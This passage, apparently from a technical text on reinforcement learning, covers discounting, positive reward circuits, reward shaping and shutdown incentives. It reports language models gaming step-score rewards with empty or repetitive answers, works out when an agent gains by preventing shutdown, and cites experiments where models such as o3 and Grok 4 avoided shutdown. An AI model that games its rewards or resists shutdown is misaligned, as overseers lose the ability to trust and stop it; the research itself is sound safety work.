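A designer can also encourage short answers by subtracting a fixed penalty for each token. Fatemi and colleagues consider this worse than discounting because the model may learn to avoid the penalty by stopping early instead of solving the problem. The trapdoor on the grid created the same incentive, and discounting the goal reward avoids it.

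They add that no single penalty suits problems of different lengths. A penalty of 0.001 per token subtracts 0.2 from the score of a 200-token answer and 10 from the score of a 10,000-token answer, which is ten times the reward for being right. Discounting never makes the score of a right answer negative, but can make it too small to matter. At γ = 0.999, a right answer is worth 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.00005 after 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues warn that if a problem needs more reasoning than the effective horizon allows, the model may fail to learn that solving it is worthwhile.

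They therefore recommend leaving γ at 1 and adjusting another setting, λ, in the PPO algorithm. PPO estimates the expected score after every token and credits each token with the changes in this estimate that follow. Each further step multiplies the weight of a change by λ, which is often 0.95. According to their analysis, a λ below 1 favours shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. It changes how credit spreads over the tokens but not the score of a complete answer.

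They trained two reasoning models with PPO on only eight maths problems, with a reward that ignored length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 54% shorter on average, and the 7-billion-parameter model's 40% shorter. Average accuracy over four tests rose slightly, but only because of large gains on a test of science and engineering questions. On the three maths tests, both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points. These experiments show that answers can shrink without a discount or a token penalty, but don't compare λ directly with either.

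### Why the results conflict

The experiments with γ differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Unit of discounting | γ below 1 | What γ reduces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | Reasoning token | Chosen to preserve training accuracy | Reward for the whole answer | Shorter answers, similar accuracy |
| Ma and colleagues | Turn | 0.95 | Credit of each turn | Fewer turns, more failures |
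| Liu, Sims and colleagues | Turn | Several, including 0.9 | Credit of each turn | Fewer turns, binary search |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu | Token | 0.99 | Credit of each token | More failures |

The simplest explanation is that a discount factor of 0.95 per turn was too low for AppWorld. By the rule in the previous section, an agent accepts a lower success rate to save d steps as long as the fraction of successes it keeps is above γᵈ. On medium tasks, the 4B model saved 3.7 turns on average. At γ = 0.95, that saving is worth losing up to 17% of successes. The model lost 6.5%, which is consistent with too strong a preference for speed.

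The 9B model's losses are harder to explain in this way. On hard tasks it saved 7.1 turns, which under discounting would offset a loss of up to 31% of successes, but it lost 49%. On medium tasks it lost 18%, and the turns it saved would offset only 16%. These estimates are rough because the mean turn counts include failed runs, but they suggest that the model did worse on hard tasks even by the discounted score. Discounting may therefore have disrupted learning as well as changed the goal. Ma and colleagues tested no value of γ between 0.95 and 1, so a γ of 0.99 per turn might still shorten runs without such losses.

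Cutting turns may also do more harm than cutting tokens. A maths question contains all the information needed to answer it, and a model can often drop repeated reasoning without losing anything. A turn on AppWorld can give the agent information it can't get by thinking, such as the contents of an alarm list. But Wang and Ammanabrolu's result suggests that discounting by the token can do harm too. None of these experiments discounted the same agent by the turn and by the token at matching rates.

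Task difficulty matters on AppWorld, but the maths results show no clear pattern. Discounting slightly lowered accuracy on OLYMPIAD and raised it on AIME, which is also hard. It may matter more whether the fastest method is also the most reliable. In the guessing game it is, because binary search uses few guesses and so avoids running out of them. On AppWorld, an agent that skips a check saves a turn but risks missing a mistake. If tasks differ in this way, a shared γ has to be high enough for the task that most needs extra turns.

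The methods also differ in how they apply the discount. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the correctness reward by γᴷ and give every token in the answer the same advantage. Apart from GRPO's rescaling, this trains the model to increase the discounted score of the whole answer. Ma and colleagues discount the final reward by γᵀ⁻ᵗ for turn t of a run with T turns. Maximising the discounted sum from the start of the run would require multiplying the update for turn t by a further γᵗ⁻¹, which would give the final reward the same weight, γᵀ⁻¹, on every turn. Without that factor, the last turn of a 16-turn run gets full credit for the final reward and the first turn gets 46%.

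Their run score is also undiscounted, so the two parts of the update optimize different objectives when γ is below 1. This may help explain why the 9B model lost more than a preference for speed would justify. But Liu, Sims and colleagues also omit the extra factor, and their agent learned binary search. Ayoub and colleagues penalized their model for changing too quickly and Ma and colleagues did not, which could also account for part of the difference.

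An experiment on AppWorld could separate some of these causes by discounting the final reward according to the number of turns in the run and leaving the turn credit undiscounted. If success still fell at γ = 0.95, the preference for short runs would be enough to cause a drop. If success did not fall, the cause would more likely be how ProCredit spreads discounted credit over the turns.

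## Lingering in rewarded states

An agent that can return to an earlier state can collect the rewards along the way again. A positive circuit is a loop of states whose step rewards add up to more than zero. The simplest example so far is a bottom-row cell of the grid, where the Stay policy earns 1 per step without moving. Longer positive circuits can include penalties, which makes them easier for a designer to overlook.

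### A loop of four cells

Suppose a track has four cells, A, B, C and D, and the goal lies just beyond D. To encourage progress, the designer gives a reward of 1 for each move from A to B, B to C and C to D. Entering the goal from D gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. From D the agent can also slide back to A, for a reward of −2. Each trip round the loop takes four steps and gives a total reward of 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1.

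The table compares two policies that start at A. One goes straight to the goal and receives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 10, and the other circles forever.

| Aggregation rule | Go to the goal | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum | 13 | **No upper limit** |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | **10.0** | 3.6 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 12.7 | **26.1** |
| Per-episode average | **3.25** | 0.25 |
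| Long-run average, restart at A | **3.25** | 0.25 |
| Long-run average, no restart | 0 | **0.25** |

Under the undiscounted sum, a larger goal reward doesn't stop the agent from circling, because the agent can always earn more by circling for longer. If the episode has a step limit, the agent earns the most by circling for as long as it can and entering the goal at the end.

Under the discounted sum, the agent faces the same choice every time it reaches D, so it does best either to leave the first time or never to leave. Circling forever gives the higher return when γ is above about 0.978. Increasing the goal reward to 100 raises that threshold to about 0.9975.

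Going to the goal gives the higher per-episode average here only because the goal is close. An extra round of the loop raises an episode's average if the loop earns more per step than the rest of the episode. If 60 unrewarded steps came before A, going straight to the goal would average 13/64, or 0.20, and every round of the loop would raise the average. The same comparison applies to the long-run average with restarts.

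### When people give the rewards

The main controlled study of positive circuits, Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), looked at agents whose only rewards came from a person watching them. Knox and Stone suspected that such agents would often find positive circuits, because people tend to give more reward than punishment. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more reward than punishment in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone also checked two of their own earlier experiments and found that 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive reward than negative, including eight whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

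In the new experiment, people recruited online trained a simulated robot frog to find water "as fast as possible". The frog moved through a grid of 30 cells, one step every 0.8 seconds, and the shortest path took 19 steps. One key gave a reward of +1 and another gave −1. The trainers didn't know these values, but they knew that pressing a key rapidly sent a stronger signal.

The agent learned from the key presses to predict the reward for each action in each cell, and used these predictions as its step rewards. It recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, so it nearly always followed the best policy for its current predictions. If it failed to reach the water, the cause was therefore the objective, not slow learning.

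The researchers assigned people at random to agents with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after the agent reached the goal five times or after 300 steps. After exclusions, the groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 people.

Success fell steadily as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, significantly fewer agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, though groups of ten and eight may be too small to detect a moderate effect.

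In 35 of the 42 cases, the rewards the agent had learned contained at least one positive circuit, so an agent that maximised their undiscounted sum would never have reached the goal. That is 83.3%, although the article's overview gives 86.6%. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded also created a positive circuit.

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step on average, whether it circles or heads for the goal. At γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 50. An agent that enters the goal gives up all later reward, so to compensate, the trainer must add about 49.5 to the final step, which takes 50 key presses in less than a second. The trainer needs to add only 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and about 1.2 at γ = 0.7. At γ = 0, the agent ignores what comes after each step, so the trainer doesn't need to compensate.

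Many trainers did adapt. Everyone in the γ = 0 group gave more positive reward than negative, while most trainers in the γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 groups did the opposite. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that only the punishment key worked. In every group, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all those that did. This pattern would be hard to explain without the idea of a positive circuit.

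A second test used fixed rewards in the mountain car task, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one. Knox and Stone took the rewards learned from 19 earlier trainers and trained new agents on them at 15 discount factors. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top within 400 steps with any of the 19 sets of rewards, which was the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. For all 19, the agent collected more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. However, the original trainers had worked with agents at γ = 0 and might have given different rewards to agents that planned ahead.

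A low γ avoids the circuits, but at γ = 0 the trainer has to teach the agent what to do in every cell and can't just reward it for arriving.

### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone considered two ways to keep γ high. The first, making every reward negative, works only if every ending is a success, and they wanted trainers to be able to teach agents to avoid an ending. They chose the second, sending the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and letting it treat the task as unending.

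In the example with 0.5 per step, circling is still worth 50 at γ = 0.99, but so is going to the goal, because the agent keeps earning afterwards. Adding a constant to the reward at every step of an unending task doesn't change the ranking of policies, so only the differences between rewards matter. If the trainer rewards useful moves even slightly more than useless ones, the agent does best to head for the goal. Circling can still be the better policy if it earns more per step than the whole route, including the reward at the goal.

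The researchers repeated the experiment with this change, using 20 to 23 people per group. Success was now about the same at every γ below 1, and the γ = 0.99 group had the highest share of agents that reached the goal five times. The share was lower at γ = 1, which is unsuitable for an unending task, but the difference from γ = 0.99 was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Praise was no longer associated with failure, and in the groups with γ up to 0.9, agents that received a higher ratio of reward to punishment were more successful.

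A high γ also had a benefit that the success rates didn't measure. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned the route and started them from ten cells off that route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. They then blocked the usual path two cells before the goal. Nine of the 19 agents found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower values. The agents with γ = 0.99 seem to have learned where the goal was as well as how to get there. They may also have visited more of the test cells during training, which would have made the first test easier.

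### When learning favours nearby states

The agent in these experiments could update every cell many times per step because there were only 30 cells. In larger tasks, most algorithms mainly update the states near the agent. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this by replacing the full updates with simulated runs of up to 40 steps from the agent's current cell. They kept everything else the same, including γ = 0.99 and the agent's return to the start after reaching the goal.

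The agents with full updates first reached the goal after 93 steps on average, and those with local updates after 272. The researchers suspect that positive rewards caused the delay. All values start at zero, so a few positive rewards give the cells around the agent higher values than distant cells it has never updated. The agent stays nearby, and the local values rise further. Until the agent gets near the goal, the trainer can't correct this by rewarding steps there. A negative reward for each step instead drives the agent to explore.

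With local updates, returning the agent to the start no longer gave a clear advantage. Agents in the episodic and unending versions had similar success overall. After finding the shortest path, agents strayed from it in 7 of 9 cases in the episodic version and 4 of 11 in the unending one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was, so that a trainer who only punished the agent would teach it to jump into the pit. Full updates in an unending task again worked best. But in the episodic version, agents with local updates were significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times than agents with full updates. Weaker optimisation can improve performance on the real task when the agent's objective is wrong, in this case probably because it makes the agent less likely to find a positive circuit.

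Knox and Stone concluded that agents learning from human reward should either use a low γ or treat the task as unending. At the time, they recommended the low γ for practical use because they had no solution for local updates. They suggested starting the predicted rewards near the average reward instead of at zero, but didn't test this idea.

### Step scores in language model training

A language model never returns to exactly the same state, because its text keeps growing, but it can repeat a kind of step that scores well. For example, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a second model scored each step of the answer to a maths problem. Training on the sum of these scores taught the language model to think without solving the problem.

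The result follows from how a sum assigns credit: training credits each step with its own score plus all later ones. In the researchers' example of a nine-step answer, the three thinking steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credits because of mistakes near the end. Training therefore discouraged even the two solution steps that had good scores of their own, 0.90 and 0.70.

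Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that the score of an answer is the score of its worst step:

min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

The worst step in the example came seventh and scored −0.70, so the first seven steps each receive a credit of −0.70. The last two receive 0 because they can't change the minimum. In practice, the researchers used a weighted sum that gives the most weight to the lowest scores.

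An extra step can never raise the minimum, so no positive circuit is possible under this rule, however high the scores.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five maths tests. A checked answer is one that a program has compared with the known solution.

| Training reward | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores | About 30 |
| Minimum step score | 49.3 |
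| Checked answers only | 48.3 |
| Minimum step score, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. The sum's figure in the table is from step 80, while the other trained models' figures are for the best version saved during training. The five separate results for the minimum average 48.3, not the 49.3 that the paper reports, so step scores alone were probably about as good as checked answers alone. On one of the tests, step scores reached the same accuracy as checked answers in about 30% of the training steps. The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, where it solved 33 of the 40 questions, compared with 24 for either method alone.

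Using the minimum delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. They attribute it to the scoring model, which processes an answer from left to right and cannot detect that nothing will follow a harmless opening. The minimum adds to the problem because it does not reward the model for continuing, so one harmless step can score higher than a full solution with a single doubtful line.

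The model also exploited an earlier version of the training formula, which subtracted an average score at every step, so answers with more steps lost more. Because the scoring model used blank lines to separate steps, the language model learned to write long answers without blank lines, and each answer counted as one step.

Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented the empty replies. But a different failure occurred when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with another model, Qwen2.5-7B. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive answers passed the check. Within five updates, training had collapsed and the model was repeating itself at length. When the researchers gave such answers no reward, the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their measure of repetition missed.

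### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Adding rewards for progress, known as reward shaping, can accidentally create positive circuits. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting the same progress reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually measures how close the state is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

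γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potentials of A, B, C and D on the four-cell track are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and γ = 1, each forward move still earns 1, but sliding back from D to A now earns −3 instead of −2, so the rewards around the loop sum to zero. In the original design, each loop earned a net reward of 1 because the slide back subtracted only 2 of the 3 units earned by moving forward.

The proof for any γ takes two lines. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

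[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these potentials cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. If γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero, shaping changes the scores of all these policies by the same amount and does not change their ranking. This holds even if the potential is a poor guide to the goal.

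The last term is zero in two cases. In a run that never ends, it shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds. In an episode, it is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. With γ = 1, the guarantee therefore requires episodes that end. The final step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up, so entering the goal from D earns 10 − 3 = 7.

Giving a non-zero potential to a state that ends the episode can change the best policy. Suppose the agent is at D, which has a potential of 3, and can try a jump that reaches the goal 20% of the time and otherwise ends the episode in failure. It can also step into a pit beside D, which ends the episode with no reward. The jump is worth 2 on average and the pit 0. If the designer gives the pit a potential of 3 because it is near the goal, and the other endings 0, the shaped scores with γ = 1 are 2 − 3 = −1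 for the jump and 3 − 3 = 0 for the pit, so the pit becomes the better choice. If the pit's potential is also 0, its score falls to −3 and the jump is better again.

The γ in the shaping formula must also match the γ in the agent's objective. When the formula's γ is below 1, a step that makes no progress can earn a positive reward. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 0.9. An agent that stands still five steps away earns 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 per step. Its discounted total is 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5, the same total that an agent walking to the goal earns from shaping. If the designer trains the agent on the undiscounted sum instead, the total from standing still grows by 0.5 per step without limit, so the shaping has created a positive circuit.

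With γ = 1 in the shaping formula and zero potential at the end, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the sum of an episode of n steps, and so adds −Φ(s₀)/n to its average. Unless the starting potential is zero, this amount depends on the episode's length and can change which policy has the best per-episode average. The long-run average of an unending run doesn't change, because the shaping total stays within fixed bounds while the number of steps grows.

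Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every task. The undiscounted case suggests why. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the requirement that the added rewards sum to zero around every loop. If the agent can get from any state to any other, all routes from one state to another must then have the same total added reward. The total from a fixed starting state to each state is therefore a potential, and each added reward is the difference between two potentials.

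Shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged but affects how an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that instead adds the potentials to its initial value estimates, so a good potential has the same effect as good initial estimates.

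The potential can even change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential derived from a model trained on images and text. ProCredit's progress rewards are also differences in a progress measure, but the credit for passed checks remains when a run ends, so these rewards can change which policy is best.

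Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the final potential is zero and only the goal is rewarded, every episode that misses the goal gets the same score, however close it came. Its method allows nonzero potential in final states, which can change the best policy but gives the agent more to learn from when it fails.

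Potential-based shaping preserves an existing task reward, so it would not have solved the problem in Knox and Stone's experiments, where the trainers' key presses were the only reward.

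## Episode length and the incentive to avoid shutdown

Switching an agent off ends its rewards, just as any other end to the episode would, so every later step counts as zero. By the sign rule for episode length, the agent gains by staying on if it expects positive rewards and by stopping if it expects negative ones. How much reward it will give up to do either depends on the aggregation rule.

### The price of staying on

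Suppose an operator is about to shut an agent down. The agent can prevent this at a cost of 5 on the current step, and it then earns 1 on every later step. If it accepts the shutdown, it scores 0. Under the discounted sum, prevention is worth

−5 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −5 + γ/(1−γ)

The net gain from preventing shutdown is −1 at γ = 0.8, zero at γ = 5/6 and +4 at γ = 0.9. The threshold rises if the agent loses more reward by preventing shutdown, reaching 0.99 for a loss of 99. It also rises if the method is unreliable. With the original loss and a method that works only half the time, the agent should try it only when γ is above 10/11.

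Under the long-run average, staying on scores 1 and shutdown scores 0, and no finite total loss of reward changes either score. Even an attempt to avoid shutdown with a one-in-a-million chance of success therefore raises the expected score. Under the undiscounted sum, the agent should accept the loss if avoiding shutdown gains it more than five steps.

If the agent is rewarded for its per-episode average, whether it should accept a penalty to avoid shutdown depends on its past rewards. An agent that has averaged 1 or more per step so far should never do so, because the extra steps, including the penalty, average less than 1. An agent that has averaged 0.5 over ten steps should accept the penalty if it can gain more than 11 further steps.

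If each later step instead brings a reward of −1, the agent does better by being shut down. At γ = 0.9 it would give up as much as 9 in reward to bring about the shutdown, and under the long-run average it would give up any finite amount. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 model by Martin, Everitt and Hutter with a "death" state that the agent can't leave, in which one kind of agent heads for that state as soon as it can. Some researchers have proposed making shutdown the agent's goal, so that it does useful work to earn shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that such an agent might behave badly on purpose to get itself shut down.

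### Counting reward functions

The example assumes a particular reward, but Alexander Turner and colleagues considered many reward functions in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad explains their method in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). They treat shutdown as a state that leads only to itself and can have any reward, not just zero. They then take a reward function and shuffle its values among the states. One action "tends" to be optimal over another if it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions.

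Suppose an agent can shut itself down or enter a room with two states, A and B. It enters at A, can move to B, and can stay in either forever. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step to shutdown, A and B. Under the long-run average, the agent does best by staying in the state with reward 2, so entering the room is best in four of the six cases.

Under the discounted sum, the result in one of those four cases depends on γ. If A gives 0, B gives 2 and shutdown gives 1, the agent has to pass through A to reach B. The room is then worth 2γ/(1−γ) and shutdown 1/(1−γ), so the room is better only if γ is above 1/2. If γ is below 1/2, three cases favor the room and three favor shutdown.

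Turner and colleagues proved general versions of both results:

- For every γ below 1, an action that leads to more options tends to be optimal. The two actions must lead to separate regions, and the larger region must contain a copy of the smaller one.
- Under the long-run average, optimal policies tend to avoid ending up in any one state that leads only to itself, such as shutdown.

The first result covers values of γ near 1, but it does not imply that the agent will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to do this when γ is near 1. Thorstad points out that they give no extended argument for this conjecture, and that an agent could keep its options open without disempowering people.

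The count also depends on how the designer represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can't leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the highest of twelve different rewards falls in Dreamland in five-sixths of the shuffles, so most reward functions now favour the equivalent of shutdown. If a capable agent would value all the Dreamland states alike because they are so similar, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, which also weakens the original result.

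Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent maximises its own reward function, not the shuffled versions. A person who values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100 would behave terribly if the two values were swapped, but this does not make the swap likely. The theorems don't model training, so we can't use them to work out which reward functions training produces.

### The extension to trained agents

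Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to fill this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider an agent that has learned to do well in its training states and then enters a new state from which it can't return to any of them. The rewards available from that point on had no effect on its training, so many reward functions fit that training equally well.

The proof swaps the rewards of two states. Suppose shutting down gives a single reward of 12, and another new state gives 1 on each visit. At γ = 0.9, staying in that state forever is worth 10, so shutting down is better. After the swap, staying is worth 120 and shutting down is worth 1. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that fits the training equally well and favours staying on. With ten states that the agent can keep revisiting, each function that favours shutdown has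 ten such partners. If all these functions are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in eleven.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) mainly disputes that last assumption, which implies that training has no influence on what an agent does in unfamiliar states. But current models carry over what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The theorem is correct, but how much we can infer from it about real agents depends on how much their learned behaviour generalises.

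Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about harm may infer from an urgent shutdown request that carrying on would be dangerous. In the example at the start of this section, if the request lowers the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0.4 per step, the threshold for γ rises from 0.83 to 0.93. This helps only if the agent's reward reflects the harm that worries the operator.

### Shutdown requests to current models

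Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of it.

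*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven current models responded to shutdown requests inserted into recordings of agents at work. The models could check a signature to verify who had sent the request. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in recorded sessions with software developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Without the signature check, that model's rate was 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23.0%.

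Some of the stated reasons resemble the incentive that a goal reward creates, since an agent loses that reward if it is shut down before it finishes. Putting the task first was the stated reason in 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the type of task, and being nearly finished was the reason in another 5% to 14%. Doubt about the request was the most common reason on the terminal tasks, at 39%.

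The discounted value of a goal reward also rises as the agent nears the goal. On SWE-bench, failures to comply did rise from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% at the end, but on the terminal tasks they peaked near the middle and then fell. Biyani and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, so their results can't show whether any aggregation rule causes resistance.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

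A designer could try to set the rewards so that staying on and stopping are equally good for the agent. In the first example, this happens only when γ is exactly 5/6, and any small change in the penalty or the later rewards makes one option better than the other.

Thornley and colleagues propose a more robust kind of neutrality, which they call Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent satisfies POST if:

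- it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length
- it lacks a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths

For example, the agent always chooses a short trajectory with two coins over a short one with one coin, but chooses at random between either of them and a long trajectory with three coins. No single score per trajectory can represent these choices, because both short trajectories would have to tie with the long one, and therefore with each other. The plain sum, the averages and the discounted sum all give each trajectory a single score, so none of them describes such an agent.

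Thornley and colleagues argue that choosing lengths at random doesn't imply resisting shutdown at random, because real decisions usually change the probabilities of different lengths rather than fixing the length. Suppose an agent can give up 5 units of reward to raise its chance of staying on from 10% to 90%. Under the discounted sum, with a reward of 1 per step for staying on, it should do so if γ is above about 0.86. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. It won't give up the reward, because doing so leaves it 5 worse off whether its run turns out short or long.

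POST implies this behaviour only under further assumptions. One is that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make either more likely. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that breaks this rule to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. Another is that resisting shutdown always means giving something up.

### How DReST rewards a mixture of lengths

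To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues designed the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It works as follows:

1. The agent plays the same grid repeatedly. Each run is a "mini-episode", and a series of them is a "meta-episode". The agent can't tell which mini-episode it is in.
2. The reward for each coin is its value divided by m, the largest discounted total of coins that the agent could collect in a run of that length. A perfect run therefore has a discounted sum of 1, whether it is short or long.
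3. The training program multiplies this reward by a factor that falls each time the agent repeats a length.
4. Training maximises the total over the whole meta-episode.

In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier mini-episodes with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If each length had come up equally often, N would be (i−1)/k and the factor would be 1. A length that the agent has chosen more often than that earns less, and one that it has chosen less often earns more. λ discounts repetition, while γ still discounts time within each run.

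The table shows the reward for perfect runs with two lengths, λ = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes.

| Mini-episode | Always long | Fair coin, expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 1.09 |
| Total of all 64 | 18.8 | **66.9** |

An example with two mini-episodes shows why a fair coin is best. The second earns 1.05 if its length differs from the first's and 0.95 if it doesn't. If the agent chooses the long run with probability p each time, the lengths differ with probability 2p(1−p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

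The agent must not know which mini-episode it is in, or it could plan its choices. Choosing long 32 times and then short 32 times would earn about 102, more than choosing by a fair coin flip, so the agent would learn to follow a schedule.

The factor doesn't depend on how many coins the agent collects in the current run, so collecting more always raises its reward. Thornley and colleagues prove that if a meta-episode has more than one mini-episode, every optimal policy mixes the lengths evenly and collects as many coins as possible at each length.

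### Neutrality and usefulness on the grid

They measure these two properties separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

−Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the expected fraction of the available coins, after discounting, that the agent collects given the length it chose:

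Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

In the main experiment, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The most valuable coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with ordinary coin rewards, for 131,072 mini-episodes each.

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for neutrality. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99. Usefulness was 0.94 for the ordinary agents and 0.90 for the DReST agents. The two groups learned about equally quickly.

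In a complicated task, a designer may not know m. The researchers therefore tested another grid without dividing by m, where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth x. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every x from 0.1 to 10, so the agent chose the less likely length at least 11% of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough, and a lower λ would allow larger errors.

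### Neural networks and language models

These first agents stored a separate policy for each state of a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, to train neural networks on many grids, then tested them on new ones. A later version of the paper adds two language models, which chose between better and worse results from shorter and longer runs in tasks such as writing a policy memo. The table gives results on new grids and tasks.

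| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B, before DReST | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B, after DReST | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before DReST | 0.709 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after DReST | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

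The aim of training an agent to choose episode lengths evenly is to keep it from giving anything up to influence its shutdown. In an early test, a smaller Llama model could run for longer by influencing a human overseer. It did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST training. That is a large drop, but a model choosing at random would also do so about 50% of the time.

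The later version has a sharper test. In one question, the model has a 60% chance of a short run, which would score 4, and a 40% chance of a long one, which would score 9. It can change the chances to 30% and 70%, but each score then falls by 1. A neutral agent should refuse because the result is worse at both lengths, even though the expected score rises from 6.0 to 6.5.

On such questions, Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown was 0.62 before DReST training and 0.30 after it. Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was the more likely choice on more than half of the questions before training and on less than 1% after. This supports the prediction that POST leads to neutrality, since neither model had trained on questions with uncertain lengths. But a model that samples its answers would still choose to influence shutdown about a quarter of the time. The baseline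 models also had no extra training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of DReST from that of fine-tuning in general.

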